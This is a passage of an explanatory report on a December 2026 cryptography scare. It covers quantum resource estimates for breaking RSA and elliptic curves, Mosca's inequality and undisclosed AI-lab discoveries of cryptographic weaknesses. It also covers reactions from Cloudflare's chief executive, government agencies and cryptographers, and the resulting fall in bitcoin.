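The two attacks need similar numbers of logical qubits, but breaking RSA-2048 takes about 7.3 billion Toffoli gates over all its runs, compared with 60 million for the elliptic curve. ECC's keys are shorter, which is an advantage on ordinary computers but makes ECC easier for a quantum computer to break.

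| Estimate | Target | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 (history) | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Litinski, 2023 (history) | 256-bit curve | Photonic | About 9 million | – |
| Gidney, 2025 (history) | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | About a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | secp256k1 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
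| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days |
| Same paper, parallel version | 256-bit curve | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| Same paper, parallel version | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | secp256k1 | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
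| Same paper | secp256k1 | Cat qubits | 29,588 | About an hour |

The fairest comparison is between the two estimates for breaking RSA-2048 on superconducting hardware. The number of qubits needed fell twentyfold in the six years between them. Schrottenloher attributes a factor of about four to better circuits and the rest to better physical design. Much of the further drop, to around 20,000 qubits, comes from assuming different hardware, some of it with properties nobody has yet demonstrated.

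### The case against hardware optimism

An estimate can show that a machine with certain properties would be large enough to break a key, but not whether or when anyone could build it. The mathematics is not in serious doubt. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates are enough to break P-256 with a probability of at least two thirds. The proof covers an older circuit that uses about 1,500 times as many gates as Schrottenloher's.

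One can therefore accept every gate count and still doubt that the hardware can be built. In March, Cain and colleagues wrote that the most advanced processors had a few hundred physical qubits, so Google's design would need a machine roughly a thousand times larger. The designs with fewer qubits require more of each qubit, so lowering the count may only replace one difficulty with another. Babbush and colleagues raise this objection to some rival designs, arguing that half a million qubits with simple connections are probably easier to build than 100,000 with complicated long-range connections.

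The teams also have an interest in these estimates, since Google, Oratomic, IonQ and Alice & Bob all develop quantum computers. IonQ released its estimate on the day of its investor event, according to *IonQ Compiles Shor’s Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026). The company acknowledges that no existing machine could run the attack, but links the result to its hardware roadmap for 2028.

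Skeptics may reasonably want to see smaller keys broken first. The Google team replies that this could happen too late to serve as a warning, because progress depends on passing thresholds, such as getting error rates low enough for error correction to work and linking chips together. A team that had solved those problems might move quickly from a 32-bit curve to a 256-bit one, which needs only about eight times as many logical qubits. It might also keep its best results secret.

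Alice & Bob's estimates support this reply. Its researchers propose a public milestone, solving a 512-bit discrete-logarithm problem that ordinary computers can already solve. They estimate that this would take 6,656 cat qubits, almost a third of the number needed for RSA-2048, so a team that reached the milestone would already have made substantial progress toward breaking real keys.

The absence of small demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the danger is distant. But they would also be absent if the hardware had stalled, and the threshold argument does not establish when the danger would arrive.

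Forecasts differ partly because forecasters are answering different questions. Gidney puts the chance of a capable machine "within years" above 10 percent but not above 50, and considers 10 percent high enough for anyone who works in security to act on. Long and colleagues cite work that places an attack on a 256-bit curve between 2027 and 2033 under stated hardware assumptions. Michael Osborne, chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, says attacks on high-value targets cannot be ruled out as early as 2029, according to Ivezic's *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026). Osborne's date is compatible with Gidney's odds, because an attack that cannot be ruled out may still be unlikely.

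### Mosca's inequality

Mosca's inequality also converts a forecast of when a capable quantum computer will arrive into an amount of exposed data. It adds the number of years data must stay secret (X) to the number of years migration will take (Y). If the sum exceeds the number of years until the machine arrives (Z), the difference is how many years' worth of data are exposed.

Suppose an organization's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 12 years. The data it sends between years 2 and 5 would be exposed, a total of 3 years of data (10 + 5 − 12). Data sent before year 2 would no longer need to be secret when the computer arrives, and data sent after year 5 would have post-quantum protection.

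| Machine arrives in | Years of data exposed | When the organization sent it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0 | – |
| 12 years | 3 | From year 2 to year 5 |
| 8 years | 7 | From two years ago to year 5 |
| 4 years | 11 | From six years ago to year 5 |

Each year that the machine comes sooner, or that migration takes longer, exposes another year of data. Once Z falls below 10, some of that data has already been sent, and even an immediate migration could not protect it from an attacker who recorded it. Ivezic estimates that migration takes 5 to 7 years for small enterprises, 8 to 12 for medium ones and 12 to 15 or more for large ones. If migration took 12 years and the machine arrived in 12 years, 10 years of data would be exposed.

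The inequality gives an upper limit on the damage, because it assumes that the attacker recorded everything and can decrypt it all. TLS 1.3 connections normally use fresh keys, so each recorded session requires its own attack. At 18 minutes per key, Google's design could break about 29,000 keys a year, and Oratomic's 10-day version only 36. The owner of an early machine would have to choose targets, so diplomatic messages are more likely to be attacked than a clinic's appointment list. Old TLS 1.2 sessions that all relied on one long-lived RSA key are more exposed, because breaking that key would decrypt all of them.

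### Why signatures follow a different logic

For most signatures, X drops out of the inequality because a forged signature works only while someone still accepts the old method. Attackers can therefore forge signatures only if the migration time (Y) is longer than the time until the machine arrives (Z). If the migration takes 5 years and the machine arrives in 12, the organization has 7 years to spare. If the machine arrives in 4 years, attackers have a year in which to forge signatures.

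A single forgery can do far more harm than a single decrypted session, even though the threat of forgery looks less pressing than the threat to stored data. Root certificates and code-signing keys are especially exposed because breaking one gives an attacker lasting access, as Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) explains. The scarcity of early machines protects these keys much less than it protects bulk traffic. Even an attack that took 264 days could be worthwhile against a root key that devices will trust for another decade.

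Migration can also take longer for signatures, because certificate authorities, hardware suppliers and auditors all have to make changes, and operators must then turn off the old methods so that an attacker cannot force a connection back to them. Cloudflare expects this to take years, and cited both March papers when it set a 2029 target that included signatures. Its product director, Sharon Goldberg, nevertheless expects attackers to keep using cheaper methods, such as unpatched flaws and malicious links, where those still work.

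Unlike most old signature keys, Bitcoin's can stay valuable indefinitely. About 1.7 million bitcoin are locked in a way that puts the public key on the blockchain. Owners who still have their private keys can move these coins once the network supports post-quantum signatures. Coins whose private keys are lost will remain exposed unless the Bitcoin community changes the rules for spending them.

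## What company leaders said about findings not yet published

Anyone can check the quantum estimates, but few people have seen the AI companies' discoveries. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, has been the most outspoken of those who have. On the night of December 2, he told people on X to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries and described them much more calmly. By December 6, neither company nor the government had named an affected algorithm.

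### The rumour that came first

Cryptographers had been uneasy since October, when OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* that some of the best-known cryptographers were worried about what further progress might bring.

The rumour began in late November, when the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He based this on several sources he considered reliable, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. As the rumour spread, it became a more specific claim that AI had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes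 another version, in which AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would break post-quantum encryption as well as RSA.

That weekend, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to a page on the website of CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, for a statement it had not yet published. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Elon Musk then said he was hearing "from a few people" that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048, which by his own description was hearsay. On Monday, November 30, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were reviewing the claim. Tangermann's headline presented this as a warning that RSA "may have been cracked", but the agency's review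 did not mean it endorsed the claim.

Some real results made the rumour easier to believe. Newsroom America's summary mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude, two weaknesses that Google DeepMind's agents found in 1,024-bit RSA systems, and a 270-digit number that an Anthropic engineer factored with Claude's help. None of these comes close to breaking RSA-2048. Claude coordinated computing capacity for the factoring project but did not discover a new algorithm. By the standard estimate for the best published method, factoring a 617-digit RSA-2048 modulus would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring the 270-digit number.

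Anthropic published its lattice papers on Monday night, and CIRG's statement turned out to be about them. This seemed to explain the rumour, but it explained only the link that Weis had shared and didn't rule out a second discovery. The government announced one on Wednesday, which supports Aaronson's general claim. Nobody has produced evidence for the claim that a lab had broken RSA-2048, and later accounts suggest it is wrong.

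### Prince's remarks in order

Prince gave Fortune an interview on Tuesday, December 1, between the lattice papers and the government's warning. Nolan (2026) published it two days later in *‘This isn’t over’*. The post times in this table come from the posts' IDs.

| Eastern time | Occasion | What Prince said |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 1 | Fortune interview | The mathematical results AI labs had announced were "notably absent" of anything that would compromise modern encryption |
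| Dec 2, 10:25 pm | Cloudflare had posted the company statement about 90 seconds earlier | "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." |
| Dec 2, 10:41 pm | A user asked what was affected | "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." |
| Overnight, hour not established | A user asked whether RSA-2048 had been cracked | "There are things worse than that" (later deleted) |
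| Dec 2, 11:30 pm | A user asked whether to convert all their money to cash | No, traditional banks would probably be fine |
| Dec 3, 1:52 am | A new post | Follow the NSA's guidelines; "this is no longer a drill" |

In Tuesday's interview, Prince was talking only about results that the labs had announced, so it does not necessarily contradict the first post, although it appears to. He told Nolan that a result able to break modern encryption would be too sensitive to publish immediately, and that its discoverers would have to share it first with "critical parties". He said Cloudflare tends to learn of security flaws early because it carries such a large share of internet traffic. He may have received the briefing between the interview and the post, or he may already have known something on Tuesday and chosen his words carefully.

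Prince's 10:41 pm reply is the most alarming of the posts that remain, but it is ambiguous. "Assume" is advice to engineers about how to plan, and someone who knew that only elliptic curves were weak might give the same advice to avoid telling attackers where to look. Krčmář points out in *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* that Prince did not say what he had learned or which systems were really in danger. Prince's advice goes further than the NSA's, which still allows 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as a fallback for root certificates.

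Reporters disagree about the question behind the deleted reply. Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, says the user had asked about RSA-2048. Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting” About the End of the Internet*, suggests the question was about the new quantum-resistant algorithms. If Torpey is right, Prince could have meant that a break of elliptic curves would be worse, since most modern connections use them to agree on keys. He could also have been avoiding the question. Prince withdrew the reply and never explained it, so it is poor evidence of anything.

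Prince's reply about banks is more informative. Banks depend on RSA and elliptic curves, so he is unlikely to have expected them to be fine if he thought criminals could already break both. In the 1:52 am post he wrote that "we have time before any potential techniques are released". This places the danger in the future, and the word "potential" leaves open whether a complete attack exists.

Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, was more restrained. According to Torpey, Knecht shared a post in which the security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that the timelines for the transition had "very definitely and abruptly changed", and called this the right takeaway. An organization can act on the changed timelines without knowing which algorithm is vulnerable.

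### What "post-AI" means

In the 10:25 pm post, Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the post-quantum standards. The day before, he had told Nolan that companies had been preparing for quantum computers, but historians might conclude that they had really been preparing for AI. He reasoned that AI would make many mathematical discoveries, some of which would turn hard problems into much easier ones. If one of those problems protects a bank's connections, the bank needs new cryptography whether or not anyone ever builds a large quantum computer.

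The name "post-AI" adds a reason for the migration without changing the algorithms. It also implies more protection than the standards can guarantee. The designers of post-quantum cryptography knew they had to avoid Shor's attack, published in 1994, and could choose problems it does not solve, but nobody can list the attacks that future AI models will find. AI has already found a new quantum attack on very large structured lattices, so the standards are "post-AI" only in the sense that AI has not broken them so far.

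Prince may well agree, since he told Nolan that his "hunch" was that "this isn't over" and that further discoveries would force more changes in cryptography. That is an argument for crypto-agility as well as for the current migration. He was more optimistic about software, where he expected two years of frightening disclosures before AI had found the old flaws and developers had fixed them. Unlike a program, which has a limited amount of code to search, mathematics has no point at which researchers could say they had found every attack.

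### The charge of "vagueposting"

Paul Tassi, a Forbes contributor, accused Prince of "vagueposting about the end of the internet", or hinting at something dramatic without saying what it was. Landymore thinks Prince was using the moment to spread fear and raise the standing of his company, Cloudflare, which sells security to websites and has offered post-quantum encryption since 2022. Cloudflare's shares rose about 15 percent the next day.

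The rise in the share price does not show that the posts were dishonest. Caputo and colleagues report that cybersecurity stocks rose sharply as investors tried to make sense of the warnings, so Cloudflare would probably have gained something even if Prince had stayed silent. On Tuesday he said that nothing the labs had announced threatened modern encryption, even though he had the same commercial interest then. Inventing the briefing would also have been a large risk, because seven other signatories and the government could have contradicted him.

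Torpey raises a second possible interest. In February 2025, Prince replied "Short Bitcoin?" to Microsoft's announcement of a new quantum chip, and Bitcoin fell sharply after his December posts. Prince said that night that he held no cryptocurrency. So he had nothing to lose from the fall, but this does not show that he had bet on it.

A better criticism is that the posts gave defenders almost no information they could use. One user told Prince that he would have to "show actual evidence for anyone to move". Landymore accepts that publishing the details before people can protect themselves would be irresponsible, but considers sensational warnings just as reckless.

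Prince's argument on Tuesday for telling "critical parties" first answers part of this, because people briefed in confidence cannot produce evidence on request. That justifies keeping the details private, but it doesn't justify hinting at them publicly. The NSA had already published instructions that any engineer could follow, and Prince could have linked to them at 10:25 pm, as he more or less did three and a half hours later.

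### OpenAI's internal instruction

Before the government spoke, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Torpey writes that these included factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography depend on. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment.

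This message is in one respect better evidence than Prince's posts. Chen was writing to colleagues, and banning a promising line of research has a downside for a company that sells AI partly on its mathematical ability. The message suggests that OpenAI's managers thought their models might find an attack. It does not show that the models had found one, since a cautious manager could send the same message to prevent that from happening.

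### The other signatories and Musk

Google's part is less clear. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that Google also told the government, "to a lesser extent" than Anthropic and OpenAI, that its AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. In the joint statements, Google has not put its name to any claim of a discovery.

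Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle signed the same two sentences as the others. Their signatures support Prince's advice to migrate, but do not confirm his briefing or support his advice to treat all RSA and elliptic-curve systems as affected.

After the companies' statement, Musk declared that "older protocols are no longer secure", according to Heffernan. Neither the agencies nor the companies had gone that far. Musk may have learned more since the weekend, when he was passing on what a few people had told him, but in the quoted words he cites no briefing or other new source, and he doesn't specify which protocols he meant. An engineer could call TLS 1.2, an older protocol, insecure for reasons unrelated to AI.

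### Britain's confirmation

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, was the first official outside the United States to vouch for the findings. On December 3 he told journalists that there had been a "new" and "valid" discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse said it concerned other algorithms currently in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

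Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. This makes him better informed than most commentators, but not fully independent. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the work themselves or relied on the NSA's judgement. His description of the work as "valid" is strong evidence if they checked it, but adds much less if they relied on the NSA.

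He also gave the clearest public indication of who might exploit the weakness, saying that he did not expect criminals to be able to use it and that it would remain "the domain of national security". He may have meant that only states could afford the attack, or that few organizations know how to carry it out. If he meant the second, the protection would end as soon as someone published or stole the method.

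### The discoverers speak

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued their own joint statement on December 5. They wrote that their researchers had "separately" discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online, while testing unreleased models in recent months. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers.

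This answers several questions that the government had left open. It confirms which companies made the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times had already named them on December 3. It also rules out programming errors and the theory that the lattice papers were behind the warning. The companies' description fits a weakness in RSA, elliptic curves or a less common method such as pairing-based cryptography, so an engineer can't tell from it which one is affected.

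The word "separately" could matter a great deal, because the companies do not say whether both teams found the same weakness. If they did, a third team with a similar model could probably find it too, and it may not stay secret for long. If they found different weaknesses, more than one kind of cryptography may be vulnerable. The companies warn that American laboratories "are not the only research labs", and they are hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

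The companies write that the findings "aren’t an immediate threat to the public", which does not rule out a threat to governments and matches Whitehouse's remark about national security. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement to suggest that the companies' technology is not close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. That may be true, but it goes beyond the companies' wording, which would also fit a complete attack that only governments could afford.

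The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. But they defend the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. RSA earned its reputation this way, but academic cryptographers usually publish their attempts so that others can judge how serious a weakness is.

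Caputo and colleagues describe the statement as part of a coordinated effort with the Trump administration to calm people after a week of mixed messages. A US official told them that "bank accounts are not being drained" and "the world is not ending". Johnson blames the lack of details for the wilder fears, including that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

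Much of that confusion looks avoidable. The companies could have said on December 2 that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. Attackers could not have learned from this which algorithm to study. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so the delay may not have been their choice. Naming the algorithm would be a harder decision because it would help rival researchers as well as defenders.

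### "With enough computing power"

Axios reported on December 6 that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they "plausibly could" with enough computing power. This is the most specific account of the findings so far, and one of the hardest to check. According to Constantin's account of the report, the labs began private talks in the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. The administration then asked the labs to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Constantin notes that The Next Web has not verified the report.

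"Enough computing power" could mean two different things. The labs may have an algorithm that would recover a real key if run on a large enough computer. The main uncertainty would then be how much it costs to run, and that cost falls with each new generation of chips. Alternatively, the labs may have only a partial result and expect their models to find a complete attack if they use more computing power for the research. In that case, nobody yet knows how to break a key or whether the missing mathematics exists.

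The reported request for a pause fits the second meaning better, because stopping research can prevent or delay a discovery but does nothing about an algorithm the labs already have. The first meaning fits the published statements at least as well, since the companies say they found weaknesses, not that they expect to find them. Both could be true if the labs have an attack that needs too much computation to be practical and think further research would reduce the amount needed.

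The reported timing is somewhat reassuring. If officials had learned in the summer of an attack that an adversary could soon use, they would probably not have waited until December to warn military network operators. But the labs may have improved their results since then. According to Axios, the labs' disclosures led the NSA to issue its warning earlier than even the companies had expected.

Axios also reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. If they are right, Prince's assurance that there is time before anyone releases the techniques depends on the labs' security as well as their discretion. An organization whose secrets a foreign government would want therefore cannot safely base its migration schedule on when the techniques might be published.

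## How outside cryptographers and financial markets judged the warning

Cryptographers who had not been briefed could judge the discoveries only from two government texts, a handful of posts and one another's guesses. None of the best-known commentators claimed to have seen an attack on RSA or elliptic curves, but nearly all advised moving to post-quantum cryptography anyway. They disagreed about whether the NSA's wording suggested a weakness in 256-bit curves such as P-256.

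In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that academic cryptographers have largely said nothing about the private findings. As he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. The public debate therefore overrepresents people without inside knowledge, and an eminent cryptographer's silence is not evidence for or against the warning.

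### "No evidence" of a break

Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, gave the bluntest response. According to Torpey, he wrote that rediscovering "a decade-old cryptographic policy", the NSA's removal of P-256 from its approved list, was not the same as discovering a breakthrough. Hurst was milder. He trusts Valsorda's judgment but read the same list of algorithms "with less confidence", for much the same reason as Kobeissi. He added that engineers don't need to settle the disagreement to know what to do.

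Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, offers another innocent explanation. The NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so by listing NIST's curves and omitting Ed25519 it is not declaring Ed25519 insecure. (Garrett works on firmware and security, and warns readers that he is not a cryptographer.)

On December 3, Eamonn Postlethwaite, who lectures in cryptography at King's College London, gave three possible explanations for the warning in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new algorithm for a problem such as factoring or the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a more efficient quantum algorithm for one of those problems, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers. He saw no public evidence that made any of them more plausible than the others. Two days later, Anthropic and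 OpenAI described weaknesses in the cryptography itself, which makes better error correction unlikely but does not rule out a quantum algorithm.

According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce also thought people were over-reading the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found a similar view among the experts he consulted, who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but told businesses to move quickly.

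These experts are right about the public record. But the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders would have no evidence of a break even if one existed.

### The case for a partial weakness

The NSA also told operators to look for pairing-based cryptography, which Valsorda took as another hint that the trouble lies with elliptic curves whose groups have about 2²⁵⁶ points. Most pairing-based systems use groups of that size. Even the popular curve BLS12-381, whose name suggests something larger, has a 255-bit group size. Kobeissi's objection applies here too, since the NSA's approved lists do not include pairings either.

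Bruce Schneier, a veteran cryptographer and security writer, reached a similar view through different reasoning. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he wrote that the NSA's advice surprised him at first because post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied than the old ones, so he would expect AI to find more weaknesses in them. He reasoned that the advice makes sense if the NSA knows of a flaw in the older methods, and concluded from the list that the flaw was probably in elliptic curves. He expected a result that "significantly weakens the current parameters" without exposing working systems. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than they expected, even if the attack is impractical.

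Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken and other things were safe for now. He did not know the details, and said that they matter. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton told the Science Media Centre that AI had found theoretical weaknesses that have no practical use at present because of "cost and other technical reasons". He called this "our current understanding" but did not give a source. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is not affected.

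These opinions are not independent. Schneier quotes Valsorda at length, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) relies on both. Much of the apparent agreement comes from one reading of one list and a few unnamed sources. Google gave the warning better support when it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that its browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. Some websites will have to replace their certificates within fifteen weeks, and Google would be unlikely to require that because of a blog post.

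Wang suspects that the NSA had known since 2015 of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves and spoke up only because AI models could now reproduce it. The theory would explain why the agency dropped P-256, but so would an ordinary preference for larger safety margins on secret networks. Wang offers no direct evidence for the theory.

### Taking the warning seriously because of its source

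Schneier thought the panicked statements were unwarranted, but he gave a separate reason for concern that doesn't depend on any theory about curves. He wrote that the NSA "does not make these sorts of statements lightly". Thomas Ptacek, the security researcher who thought the transition timelines had changed abruptly, said the cryptographers he talks to were taking the warnings "deadly seriously". Gary Brickhouse, security chief at the consultancy GuidePoint, told Alspach that the matter was "not something that we can ignore".

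The NSA's advice is a sound reason to start work, because the agency knows more than its audience and has staked its credibility on the advice. But it doesn't help engineers decide which systems to fix first. Soghoian finds it odd that the most useful source of technical information has been the NSA, which much of the cryptographic community regards as a malicious actor.

NIST might have been a more trusted voice, but its December 3 statement was short. According to Soghoian, NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organizations to accelerate aggressively and promised a stricter timetable for retiring the older methods. NIST had finalized the current timetable only in October. The statement named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

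Soghoian mainly worries that organizations will respond with something like the Y2K upgrade without the years of planning and testing, and take down important systems in the process. That risk is highest for those who act on the most alarming interpretation. A company that replaces every certificate in a month because RSA might be broken could easily cause an outage, while switching on hybrid key exchange in an up-to-date web server carries little risk.

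### How a discovery could affect "some cryptography"

A mathematical advance can weaken some systems without affecting most others. The possibilities below all fit the agencies' phrase "some cryptography currently in use", though later statements make some of them less likely.

**A faster algorithm exists but matters only for short keys.** The best public attack on an elliptic curve searches for collisions. The attacker adds random multiples of the base point G to random multiples of the victim's public key Q until two different sums give the same point. On the 19-point toy curve from earlier, suppose 2G + 3Q and 16G + Q both equal (3, 1). Then 2Q = 14G, so Q = 7G and the private key is 7. Finding a collision usually takes about as many attempts as the square root of the number of points, which gives the figure of 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256.

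In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) relays speculation that a new algorithm needs only about the cube root, and that nothing has changed for RSA. The table shows the effect this would have in bits of security, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

| Curve | Security with the square-root attack | Security if the rumor is true |
|---|---|---|
| P-256, Curve25519, Bitcoin's secp256k1 | 128 bits | 85 bits |
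| P-384 | 192 bits | 128 bits |
| P-521 | 260 bits | 174 bits |

An attack on P-256 would become several trillion times cheaper, but Cook estimates that the energy alone would still cost about $100 million. Other rough calculations range from $10 million to $1 billion. P-384 would be as strong as people used to expect P-256 to be.

The rumor fits the NSA's continued approval of P-384 and the British view that criminals could not exploit the discovery. But it may have been invented to fit, since anyone who had read the NSA's list could have worked backwards to a formula that leaves P-384 secure. In 1997, Victor Shoup also proved that an attack using only the addition of points needs a number of steps close to the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a cube-root algorithm would have to exploit something else about the curves.

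ECC's small keys have always made it vulnerable to this kind of surprise. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out years ago in *A riddle wrapped in a curve* that a 256-bit curve is as secure as 3,072-bit RSA only because the known attacks on curves are so poor, which "leaves no room for error". Even modest but sustained progress in those attacks would endanger the smallest standard curves first.

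Some weaknesses affect only particular curves or parameters. In the late 1990s, mathematicians found that if a curve has exactly as many points as its modulus, a short calculation reveals the private key. Designers now count the points and reject such curves. Bernstein (2025), in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?*, gives an example from ordinary discrete logarithms, which use multiplication instead of curve points. In 2020, researchers solved the problem for a binary field of 30,750 bits, but the record he gives for a prime modulus that year was only 795 bits. Binary fields therefore need far longer keys, although the two versions of the problem look alike.

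A discovery of this kind could affect P-256 but not Bitcoin's curve, or the reverse. Cryptographers had long suspected that the NSA, which supplied the seeds for NIST's curves, had planted a weakness in them. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) credits researchers at Anthropic with clearing the curves of that suspicion in October. The curves could still have a weakness that nobody planted.

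*On the Juniper backdoor* describes a flaw that Juniper Networks disclosed in its NetScreen products in 2015, which could let a knowledgeable eavesdropper decrypt their VPN traffic. The flaw did not affect other manufacturers' customers, and a patch fixed it. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI has since ruled out an implementation flaw of this kind.

One possible explanation for the warning is a weakness in an older algorithm. The NSA's list also includes DSA and outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman, which Valsorda says have essentially disappeared from web connections and SSH. An attack on them would hurt owners of old equipment but would hardly explain the rush or why Google is abandoning P-256.

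int08h points out that the cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that needs many signatures from one device would threaten a busy server more than a rarely used key. One that needs a giant table, computed once, might cost $100 million for the first key but very little for the thousandth, because millions of users share the same curve. int08h advises readers to "head for the bunkers" if an attack needs only the public key and also works on Curve25519 and pairings.

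### The fall in bitcoin

Investors had no more information than the cryptographers but had to decide overnight whether to sell. Bitcoin fell as much as 14 percent, from about $59,300 to nearly $50,900, its lowest price since August 2024. About $200 billion left the cryptocurrency market in 24 hours, according to a Reuters figure that Torpey cites.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, gives a timeline that helps place the fall.

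| Eastern time | Event | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2, by 12:35 pm | The agencies issue their statement and the NSA its advisory | – |
| Dec 2, 10:23 pm | Cloudflare posts the company statement | – |
| Dec 2, 10:25 and 10:41 pm | Prince posts his warnings | About $59,300 shortly afterwards |
| Dec 3, before 8:30 am | Selling reaches its worst point of the morning | About $50,900 |
| Dec 3, 4:22 pm | Nine Bitcoin developers announce their plans | – |
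| Dec 4, about 12:20 pm | – | About $56,100 |

The plunge came at least ten hours after the NSA's warning but soon after the companies' statement and Prince's posts, so those late-night messages are a more likely trigger than the NSA's warning alone. Nobody can separate the effect of the companies' statement from that of Prince's first post, which came two minutes later.

James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography after the NSA's call, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). CoinDesk also mentioned movements of coins from very old wallets and renewed talk of US interest-rate rises, according to Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026). The market was already weak and had touched a two-year low near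 $55,500 in November.

Borrowing made the fall steeper. A trader who puts up $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price drops 10 percent, and the exchange sells the position automatically. That sale pushes the price down further and triggers more forced sales. Estimates of these liquidations range from $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion, probably because the estimates cover different hours or coins.

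Ordinary holders sold too. CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026) reports that investors withdrew a net $715.6 million from US bitcoin funds on December 3. The analytics firm Glassnode calculated that holders who sold that day took about $4 billion in losses, a record. That figure is based on what the sellers had paid for their bitcoin, so it includes losses from the long decline before December.

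Bitcoin had recovered about three fifths of its fall by midday on December 4, when the price ticker beside Basis Desk's *Google Chrome to Untrust ECDSA P-256 CA Keys by March 2027* (2026) showed $56,109. The recovery may not have lasted. On the evening of December 5, Halvorsen (2026) described a much smaller rebound in *Bitcoin Slides 15% on Quantum Warnings, Then Recovers $2,000*. The ticker on CoinLab's undated report, *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026), shows $47,044, below the December 3 low.

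### Why bitcoin is exposed

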